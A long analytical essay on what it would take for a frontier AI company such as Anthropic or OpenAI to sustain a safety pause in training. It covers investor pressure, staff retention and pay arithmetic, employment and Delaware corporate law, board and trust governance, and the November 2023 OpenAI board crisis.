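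Amazon has conflicting interests in a pause. It would lose money as a shareholder if Anthropic's value fell, but as a competitor it would gain time to catch up. As a supplier, it would still collect its minimum payments but lose any sales above them. Outsiders can't tell which interest would prevail, and different parts of the company may well disagree.

Owning shares in a company does not guarantee loyalty to it. Before Fable 5 was suspended in June, Amazon had reportedly taken its findings about the model to the White House. That doesn't prove a commercial motive, since telling the government may have been the responsible thing to do if the weakness was serious, and the suspension cost Amazon something as a shareholder. But a company that pauses over a dangerous model will hold much alarming evidence, and its strategic investors may ask to see it before they ease a contract. The company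 should expect that evidence to reach officials.

Anthropic has limited these investors' formal power by issuing non-voting shares. According to its S-1, these Class N shares are held mainly by "strategic business partners", and most of them gain a vote when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A supplier that holds Class N shares still has its contracts and its influence in Washington.

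Suppliers can also argue publicly against a slowdown. At a September conference where Amodei repeated his call for slower development, Nvidia's chief executive advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells AI chips, so investors should allow for its interest in the outcome, as they would for Anthropic's.

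### Preparing investors for a pause

It is cheapest to warn investors before they buy. If Anthropic had said plainly that it might halt training for six months, and buyers had paid 6.7% less as a result, it would have raised about $8 billion less from its November sales of nearly $120 billion. It would still have raised more than $110 billion, and its shareholders would have had much less cause for complaint. The warning needs to be specific to have this effect. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Google included the phrase "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but it was not binding.

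Raising cash early removes private investors' main threat, which is to refuse further funding. Sharma advises boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including its effects on cash, customers and pay, before they approve a launch. Anthropic could easily afford such a delay, even with no customer revenue. At the average rate for the coming year, 90 days of computing would cost it about $17 billion, or 7% of its roughly $250 billion in cash and investments. OpenAI, which is projected to run deficits, should model the same delay before its next funding round and raise enough to cover it.

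Patient capital is hard to find. Some investors buy when others sell, as Cathie Wood's firm ARK did when it bought $90.8 million of Anthropic shares around the second-day fall, Dina reports, but that is less than 0.01% of the company's value. A company would get more protection from a few large holders who agree in writing to keep their shares for years, ideally after reading its policy on pauses. It should also avoid announcing a pause just before early shareholders become free to sell, when many shares may reach the market at once.

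Stating what would end the pause addresses the largest loss in the table, which comes from the fear of further pauses. On those figures, convincing buyers that a six-month pause won't be repeated is worth at least $118 billion. The company should name the evidence it needs to resume work, such as test results confirmed by an outside group, and give an honest range for how long this might take. It can't promise never to pause again without giving up its safety policy, but it can explain what would trigger another pause so that investors can judge how likely one is.

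### Whether a listing makes a pause harder

The usual view is that public shareholders make restraint harder. A listed company has a share price that everyone can see fall, analysts who expect steady growth and lawyers ready to sue. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test of a public-benefit pledge comes when it "becomes costly". Sharma asks whether anyone at such a company can insist on missing a revenue target.

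But the listing also brought in money that the company never has to repay. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* adds that listing makes Anthropic less reliant on Google and Amazon, whose interests are the most complicated. Public disclosure helps too, since shareholders who bought after reading about possible delays have weaker grounds for complaint than private backers who heard only a sales pitch.

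For Anthropic, the second argument is stronger for a pause of up to about a year. Its shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't withdraw their money from the company or outvote the founders, and a lower share price doesn't stop it from paying its bills. A company that listed with little cash, or without protecting its founders' control, would be in a much worse position than a private one with loyal backers. In a pause of several years, Anthropic would lose this advantage too, because it would probably need to raise money again at the market price at the time.

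The most immediate harm from a falling share price is the risk of losing staff. Employees hold much of their pay in shares, and a researcher whose shares drop by a third can ask a rival for an offer the same day.

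## Keeping researchers and engineers

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). It spent almost six times as much on computing and infrastructure. A company that can afford to leave chips idle during a pause can therefore afford to pay its researchers generously. But researchers can leave within a week, even while the company's chip contracts are still running.

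### Why people leave a paused company

Many researchers join a frontier company to work on the strongest models. During a pause they can do that only at a rival, and they can move there quickly. On July 27, 2026, Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded, because she was exhausted. Two days later, news broke that she was joining OpenAI to lead its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

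During a halt in training, researchers who study small models can carry on, perhaps with more chips than before, but those who need large training runs have to wait. A few weeks of waiting does them little harm, but after several months they have missed a generation of models and have no recent work to show a future employer.

Staff may also doubt that the work will ever resume. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, laid off about a quarter of its employees within two months of halting its driverless cars in 2023. People who remember that will start looking for another job before they need one, and a falling share price would make them easier for rivals to recruit.

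Nobody has measured how many people a frontier company loses this way. OpenAI's halt in August was short, and no report linked that summer's departures to it. A company would probably lose very few people in a pause of a few weeks. In a pause of more than two or three months, the greatest danger is probably doubt about the restart, because every departure gives the remaining staff another reason to doubt it.

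### Jacob Coxon and the pull in the other direction

Some people leave because their company does not slow down. The best-known case is Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model and the kind of work a pause would stop.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gives the fullest account of Coxon's departure. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He left the industry and urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions".

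His resignation cost him money. Mills reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the race he was criticizing.

Coxon had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). A company that recruits people by promising caution should expect to lose some of them when they think it has broken that promise. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February, writing in his letter that "the world is in peril".

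Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under. An industry-wide slowdown would address his complaint better than a lone pause, which could leave the paused company under more pressure to catch up later.

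Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both were still working at Anthropic when they wrote this. Serious worry about AI is evidently common there, but resigning over it is rare. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" and found that they did not want a pause.

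Racing appears to drive away a small number of committed people, while a long pause would risk losing a larger, less vocal group. The second group may be growing relative to the first. 新智元 reports that Amodei has warned Anthropic's staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, each year of hiring will make a pause harder for the company to sustain.

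### Where researchers have been going

Good retention figures are scarce. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to the Thai news site RYT9, the head of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked American technology companies in August 2026 by how hard their staff are to poach. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, xAI, Palantir and Google DeepMind. The ranking came from a discussion of engineers who set up AI systems for customers, so it may not hold for researchers.

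Google has been losing people to both of its main rivals. Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic within one week in June. Shazeer had co-led Google's Gemini models, and Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from his own start-up, and he stayed less than two years, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic. According to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers go to Anthropic, though this figure is best treated as rough.

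Smaller companies have suffered more. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in a year.

Most of these people moved to the two companies whose models were ahead and whose value was rising fastest. Anthropic earned its good retention record while it was growing very fast, and that record may not hold in a pause. Even a rich company working at full speed can lose famous researchers, as Google did. A company that plans to pause should record its normal rate of resignations beforehand, or it will blame the pause for departures that would have happened anyway.

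### What they earn

Kabir calculates that Anthropic spends an average of $106,920 a month on each employee, or nearly $1.3 million a year. These figures imply a staff of about 5,300. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue at $6.6 million per employee, only slightly less than at the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic could raise everyone's pay by half for about $850 million a quarter, or 5% of its third-quarter revenue, and its rivals could afford to do the same.

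In 2025 Meta tried to build a leading research team by offering very high pay. Altman said that it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese account of the talent market by 智能涌现, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also took homemade soup to OpenAI researchers he wanted to hire. Some recruits stayed. Shengjia Zhao, who came from OpenAI, was still Meta's chief scientist in July 2026. But in September a researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after one year. Very large offers can evidently persuade researchers to move, but they are less reliable for keeping them.

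Anthropic has instead followed a principle of pay parity, which Gerut (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Under this principle, its seven founders hold about $200 billion in nearly equal parts. In 2025 Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees because he thought it unfair to pay one person many times as much as an equally good colleague. Parity prevents a good deal of resentment, but it also makes it harder to outbid a rival for the few people the company most needs to keep.

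Anthropic's S-1 lists the company's dependence on individuals as a business risk. Nolan counted Amodei's reputation among the most striking risk factors. Mowshowitz titled part of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing the slogan OpenAI's staff used in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to quit. A chief executive's reputation matters more than usual in a pause, because staff have to take his word that the reason for it is real and that it will end.

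### When leaving pays

Shares give employees a financial reason to stay only until they vest. An employee who resigns keeps vested shares but loses unvested ones, so a rival has to offer more than the unvested shares are worth. If the share price falls, the rival can offer less.

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic has unvested shares worth $4 million, about three years of the average employee's cost. A rival offers her the same salary plus $3.2 million in bonuses and shares over the same period. She likes her colleagues and dislikes moving, and would want at least $0.4 million extra to change jobs. Let V be the value of her unvested shares before the pause, f the fraction by which the price falls, O the rival's offer and S the sum she needs to make moving worthwhile. Staying is then worth

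V × (1 − f) + S

and she should leave if O is larger. The price fall at which she is indifferent is

f = 1 − (O − S) / V = 1 − (3.2 − 0.4) / 4 = 30%

If the price falls further, keeping her would take a retention grant of O − S − V × (1 − f), the difference between the two sides. The table starts from Anthropic's closing price of $88.30 on November 20, reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

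| Fall in price | Share price | Her unvested shares | Value of staying | Grant needed to keep her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $88.30 | $4.0 million | $4.4 million | None |
| 20% | $70.64 | $3.2 million | $3.6 million | None |
| 30% | $61.81 | $2.8 million | $3.2 million | None (break-even) |
| 40% | $52.98 | $2.4 million | $2.8 million | $0.4 million |
| 50% | $44.15 | $2.0 million | $2.4 million | $0.8 million |

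A single six-month pause would probably not make her leave. The estimates based on Peterson's model put the loss from such a pause at 7% to 16%, and Anthropic's shares fell by 21% without any pause between their first trade, at $111.50, and the close on November 20. Fear of repeated pauses could make her leave, since the worst case in those estimates was a fall of about 40%. She would then need a grant of about $410,000 to stay. Giving the same grant to all 5,300 employees would cost about $2.2 billion, less than 2% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held even before its listing.

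The size of the offer matters more than the share price for the people rivals want most. An offer above $4.4 million would make leaving pay even if the shares had not fallen, so no policy on pauses can protect a company from offers like Meta's.

Whether she stays also depends on how likely she thinks the share price is to recover. If she sees an even chance of a full recovery before her shares vest, she will count only half of any fall. She would then stay until the price had dropped by 60%, so she would need no grant at a fall of 50%. Persuading staff that the pause will end may therefore save the company more money than any bonus scheme.

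### What the law allows

Companies in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, can do little to stop people from leaving. State law voids almost all non-compete agreements, which forbid an employee to join a competitor for some time after resigning. Since 2024, the law has also made these agreements unenforceable regardless of where the employee signed them. Most employees in the state can resign without notice.

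A paused company cannot ask its rivals not to hire its staff. US antitrust authorities treat no-hire agreements between competitors as illegal, and in 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled employees' claims over such agreements for $415 million. A no-hire agreement would remain a problem even if several AI companies agreed to slow down together.

British law gives employers more time. A contract can require a senior researcher to give several months' notice, and the employer can send the person home on full pay until it runs out, which is known as garden leave. British courts have also enforced non-compete clauses that go no further than an employer needs to protect interests such as trade secrets. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had used clauses of up to a year for some staff.

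A six-month delay is valuable in this industry because new frontier models appear every few months, and someone who sits out that long joins a rival with dated knowledge. Keeping one person at home for six months would cost about $640,000 at Anthropic's average cost per employee. It could also hurt the company's reputation among people it hopes to hire.

Duties of confidentiality apply in both places. A researcher who moves may use general skill and experience but not the old employer's code, data or unpublished results. Enforcing this is difficult, because a researcher can warn new colleagues off an approach that failed at the old employer without leaving any evidence. California courts also refuse to block someone from taking a job merely because they might use the old employer's secrets there.

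Companies can't always hold staff to confidentiality about dangers. California, for example, protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. In 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former staff could lose vested shares for criticizing the company. A company that pauses for safety reasons would look absurd if it tried something similar.

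### What leavers take with them

Researchers carry in their heads what 智能涌现 calls a "recipe", which includes how large to make a model, how to mix the training data and which approaches have already failed. Rediscovering this is expensive, since one full training experiment can cost more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. Some candidates reveal parts of the recipe in job interviews.

The article gives two examples from China. Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, and ByteDance soon made rapid progress on models that handle images and video. Cheng Yean was a main contributor to GLM-4.5 at Zhipu, which is strong in training coding agents, and then worked on that kind of training for K3, a model from Zhipu's rival Moonshot. Much of this comes from insiders and headhunters, who have an interest in making individuals sound decisive. ByteDance also had a great deal of money and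 computing power. Still, companies are unlikely to pay such sums for people who bring no useful knowledge or skill with them.

Departures to rivals therefore shorten the time a pause can last. Suppose a company has a six-month lead over its nearest rival, and a few of its researchers join that rival and save it two months of failed experiments. The lead is now four months, so to stay ahead, the company must restart two months earlier. Coxon's departure had no such effect, because he left the industry. To protect its lead, a company should worry much more about contented researchers with good offers from rivals than about unhappy ones who might leave the industry for reasons of conscience. Some of the knowledge researchers take to a rival is about safety and could make its models less dangerous, but nobody can ensure that they share only that knowledge.

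Very few people know the whole recipe for training a frontier model. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort. Any one American company probably has a few dozen, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of the harm they do.

AI now does a large share of the work, so a company depends less on its engineers to write code, but it still depends on the people who decide what to try next. If a pause also stops the company from using its newest model internally, it will need its engineers more than before, just when they are most likely to leave.

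### What could make them stay

The most natural way to keep researchers and engineers during a pause is to move them from making models stronger to making them safer. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Their skills suited the work because the July breach had started in the systems they ran. OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards, so the move evidently did not cripple the company, but nobody has published figures on how many of those engineers stayed.

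There is plenty of safety work for reassigned staff to do. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". But someone excellent at training large models may be mediocre at designing safety experiments, and may find them dull. Reassignment is most plausible when it lasts only a few months and the work is something engineers recognize as engineering. People waiting to return to their old jobs are also poor judges of whether that is safe, so the company should give that decision to others.

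Setting aside computing power for researchers would address their complaint that they can't run experiments. If a training pause at Anthropic freed the full $2.4 billion of computing a month, 5% of it shared among 1,000 researchers would give each about $120,000 worth a month, more than the average employee costs. The company would have to exclude experiments that defeat the purpose of the pause.

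OpenAI's history suggests that promising researchers computing power helps keep them only if the company honors the promise. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complained that it had struggled to get computing power, and joined Anthropic. Reserving computing power for researchers creates little pressure to restart early. If anything, researchers who enjoy having the chips will be reluctant to give them back when the pause ends.

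Faster vesting can make staff more likely to leave. In the example above, suppose Anthropic let half of the researcher's shares vest on the day the pause began. She would keep that $2 million wherever she worked, so staying would be worth only $2.4 million more to her, compared with the rival's $3.2 million. She would do better to leave at once, even if the share price had not moved. Shorter waits before shares vest do help with recruiting, and OpenAI dropped its six-month wait for new employees in December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. A good reason to adopt them is that they also make it easier for someone in Coxon's position to speak up without losing everything.

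A tender offer is an organized sale that lets staff of a private company turn shares into cash. If it covers vested shares, it has a similar weakness, because it makes people rich enough to quit. But staff with cash have less to fear from a falling valuation and less reason to press for a restart. Some Anthropic employees sold shares privately before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company also planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the listing, while considering longer restrictions on sales afterwards.

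Those restrictions matter for the timing of a pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a series of dates on which restricted shares may become available for resale. If Anthropic paused before its staff could sell, they would be stuck with their shares as the price fell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* gives a recent example that might worry them. Shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply within six months of its listing, and employees who had held on to them lost out. OpenAI, still private, could hold a tender offer well before any pause. Holding one while secretly planning a pause would be dishonest, since the buyers would be paying too much.

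Retention grants are the most direct remedy, but whether they do harm depends on when they are paid. A grant paid when training restarts keeps people until then, but also gives them a reason to want the restart as soon as possible. If all 5,300 employees were due $410,000 each on that day, $2.2 billion would depend on a decision about safety, including payments to the people running the safety tests. Grants paid at restart are the only remedy on the list that a company should refuse outright.

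Paying the same grants on fixed dates, whether or not training has resumed, keeps staff nearly as well without rewarding a rushed restart. The company could pay a third of the money every three months, so that staff do not all become free to leave on the same day. Cash is better than shares, because shares granted at a low price would jump in value on news of a restart. The company should also pay after each period of work rather than in advance. Since January 2026, California has restricted contracts that make employees repay money if they leave, so a company might never recover a bonus paid up front.

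A clear end condition takes almost no effort to set and addresses the most damaging doubt in a long pause, which is when it will end. Staff must be able to check the condition themselves, so it could be a named set of tests and a date by which the company will publish the results. OpenAI gave no such list of tests before it restarted its largest run in August. That did little harm over a few weeks, but researchers who had waited six months without one would have had to guess each month whether to stay. A condition based on test results tempts staff to make the tests easier, so the people who set the pass mark should have no stake in the restart. A fixed restart date avoids that temptation, but the company may then resume before it has solved the problem.

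Staff who dislike a pause, or the lack of one, can influence their company without resigning. Anthropic gives its employees Class E shares, which carry no right to money but let them vote on certain limited matters. Together with the founders, employees can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

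## Who can order a pause and who can overturn it

Legally, a pause is an ordinary business decision. A chief executive can order a training run stopped, and the board of directors can reverse the order or replace the chief executive. Whether a pause lasts therefore depends on who chooses the directors, and on whether those people can resist pressure from staff and investors who want the work to resume.

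### What Delaware law allows

Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent) and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts defer heavily to directors. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption loses, however costly the decision turned out to be. Most large Delaware companies also shield their directors from paying damages for careless decisions made in good faith.

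In an ordinary corporation, directors must ultimately act for the benefit of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist had adopted to protect the site's community spirit. The court held that directors of a for-profit company may not openly pursue a policy of not maximizing its value for shareholders. An ordinary corporation's board could still defend a pause quite easily by arguing that an accident might ruin the company or bring lawsuits and harsh regulation. It would have difficulty defending the pause if it admitted that shareholders would only lose by it.

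Ignoring a danger also carries a legal risk. In 2021 the same court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of the 737 Max, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Directors must set up some way of monitoring the gravest risks and respond in good faith to warnings. The law doesn't require a particular response, so a board that responded to an alarming test result by tightening security instead of pausing would probably have done enough.

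Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom. They must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, but the statute doesn't set how much weight each gets. It protects any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A PBC's board could therefore halt training for six months purely to protect the public and record that reason in its minutes. It could also reject the same proposal after a proper discussion, and a court would probably uphold that too.

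Only shareholders, not the people a dangerous model might harm, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. In a listed PBC, $2 million of shares is enough, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the listing price. Amazon and Google own far more than that, and they qualify because the threshold is based on shares rather than votes. An investor who wanted a pause could sue under the same rule, but the court would show the board the same deference.

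### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the staff

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in the company, fills four, and a general shareholder vote fills the other three, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trust gained this power in stages. It could choose one of five directors when Anthropic created it in 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and it has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026.

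The founders control the general vote through a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it. Selling new stock does not dilute the share, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's Class A shares. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A disagreement among the founders over a pause could give outside investors a real say in three board seats.

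The trust cannot order a pause itself, because Anthropic's S-1 denies it any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block major decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter before the listing, found that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes that this gives the trust time to act through its directors.

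That route is slow and uncertain. If the trust's directors refused to stop a training run, the trustees would have to find replacements, remove the old directors and wait for the new board to vote. They couldn't dictate that vote, because Delaware directors owe duties to the company, not to whoever elected them.

If Dario Amodei ordered a six-month halt, directors who objected would need four votes to reverse it. He and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, hold two of the three board seats decided by the founders' votes. If the third director in that group also backed the halt, a reversal would need all four of the trust's directors. Before the listing, the chief executive could also break ties. One of the trust's seats had been empty since May, loops noted, so Amodei would have decided the matter himself if the board had split three to three.

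If the trust's four directors want a pause and the founders don't, the directors can order one and dismiss a chief executive who refuses. The founders can't vote those directors out by themselves, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, they can overrule the trust with the help of employees, who vote through their Class E shares. Before the listing, according to loops, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, and any way of dismantling the trust had to be in an unpublished agreement.

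Because of the override, staff votes could decide whether a pause holds. A trust that wants to impose a long halt has to persuade thousands of employees whose unvested shares would probably lose value. Some of them joined because they want a cautious company, so the vote could go either way. The override could also protect a pause if the founders and staff wanted to continue it and the trust wanted to end it.

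Trustees depend mainly on one another for their positions. Zinner reports that they appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms, so a trustee who breaks with the others may not keep the position for long. Trustees must also give the board's nominations committee advance notice of appointments. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, found that Daniela Amodei sits on this committee under an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rule that its members be independent. The notice gives management an early chance to object, though not the power to veto an appointment.

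An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that the trust's founding documents could leave it weak in practice, even if nobody intended that. The S-1 sets out the trust's election rights, which resolves part of this concern. But the trust has never publicly dismissed a director, so no one knows how it would act if a determined chief executive opposed it.

### OpenAI: a foundation that chooses every director

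On October 28, 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time. It owned about 26% of the company after the reorganization, slightly less than Microsoft, but its control over the board does not depend on the size of its stake.

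OpenAI's nonprofit foundation seems to have more formal power than Anthropic's trust. The foundation can replace OpenAI Group's whole board, while the trust can replace four of Anthropic's seven directors. In June, Axios called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. That seems wrong about formal power, since OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation too.

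The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It is the only body at the three companies with a publicly stated power to stop a product against the chief executive's wishes without first winning a vote of the company's board.

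The committee's power over training is less clear. It reviews how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but the strongest measure in the published wording is a halt to releases. If the committee can only block releases, it could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI gave these powers to the committee partly to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the reorganization. It also promised them that the directors of OpenAI Group would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security, and that it would tell them in advance about significant changes to its governance.

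OpenAI's mission rule goes further than PBC law because it bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they discuss a pause. Anthropic's directors must give those interests some weight. An attorney general can also hold OpenAI to its promises, a power no official has over an ordinary PBC's balancing duty. The attorney general is unlikely to decide how much testing a model needs, but could demand to know why the directors had overruled their own safety committee.

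OpenAI's arrangement has two weaknesses. At the time of the reorganization, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the company's directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. The Foundation also pays for its charitable work out of its stake in the company, so it would lose money if a pause lowered the company's value, a loss that Anthropic's trustees don't face. Even a fifth of OpenAI would have been worth about $170 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and a pause that cut that value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $17 billion.

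### Google DeepMind: a division without a veto of its own

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation according to its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022). Demis Hassabis, who runs the division, can delay a model as any senior manager can delay a product. Alphabet's chief executive can overrule him the same day, and no separate board, trust or foundation has the power to uphold the delay.

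After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have limited Google's control over powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing.

A pause that Alphabet's leaders supported would be hard to overturn. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with ten votes each, which give them roughly half of all votes and in practice let them decide who sits on the board. If they backed a pause, other shareholders could do little except sell their shares or sue. DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, could do little except protest if the founders opposed a pause it wanted.

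| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four of seven; the founders in effect choose three | The Foundation chooses all of them | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding about half the votes |
| Who can stop work against the chief executive's wishes | A majority of the board | A majority of the board; for releases, also the Foundation's safety committee | Alphabet's chief executive or board, against the head of DeepMind |
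| What directors weigh in a safety decision | Shareholders' money, people affected and the public benefit | The mission only | The long-term interests of shareholders |
| Who can override the body that chooses most directors | Founders and employees together | No other body inside OpenAI | Nobody, if Page and Brin agree |
| Who can go to court over the board's duties | Shareholders with $2 million of shares | Shareholders with 2%, and two attorneys general | Shareholders, under the ordinary rules |

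On paper, OpenAI gives the most legal support to a board that wants to stop, but its board once had full legal control and still lost a dispute with the company in five days.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole business in 2023 and had no fiduciary duty to investors. It had six members: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, its chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

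On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only minutes before the public. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

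Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that neither wrongdoing nor the company's safety practices had led the board to remove Altman. That left employees with no reason for the removal that they could weigh against losing a popular leader.

On Sunday, Altman came to the office as a visitor to negotiate. The directors refused to resign and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. They also approached Anthropic about a merger, which Amodei declined. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

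By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

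Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. The sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. People who had expected to become rich within weeks had a strong reason to sign, though many also plainly wanted Altman back.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The share sale went ahead. In March 2024 a law firm's review found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

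The directors could legally have refused indefinitely, but they would have had little to govern if the staff had left. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, because it gave hundreds of people a place to go together, at a company that already had the computers and a licence to use OpenAI's technology.

All this is poor evidence that staff would revolt against a pause, because the board wasn't ordering one. Training and sales would have continued under Shear, the new chief executive, who said when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees were defending a leader they liked against directors who wouldn't explain themselves. When Altman himself announced in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing down, no comparable revolt followed.

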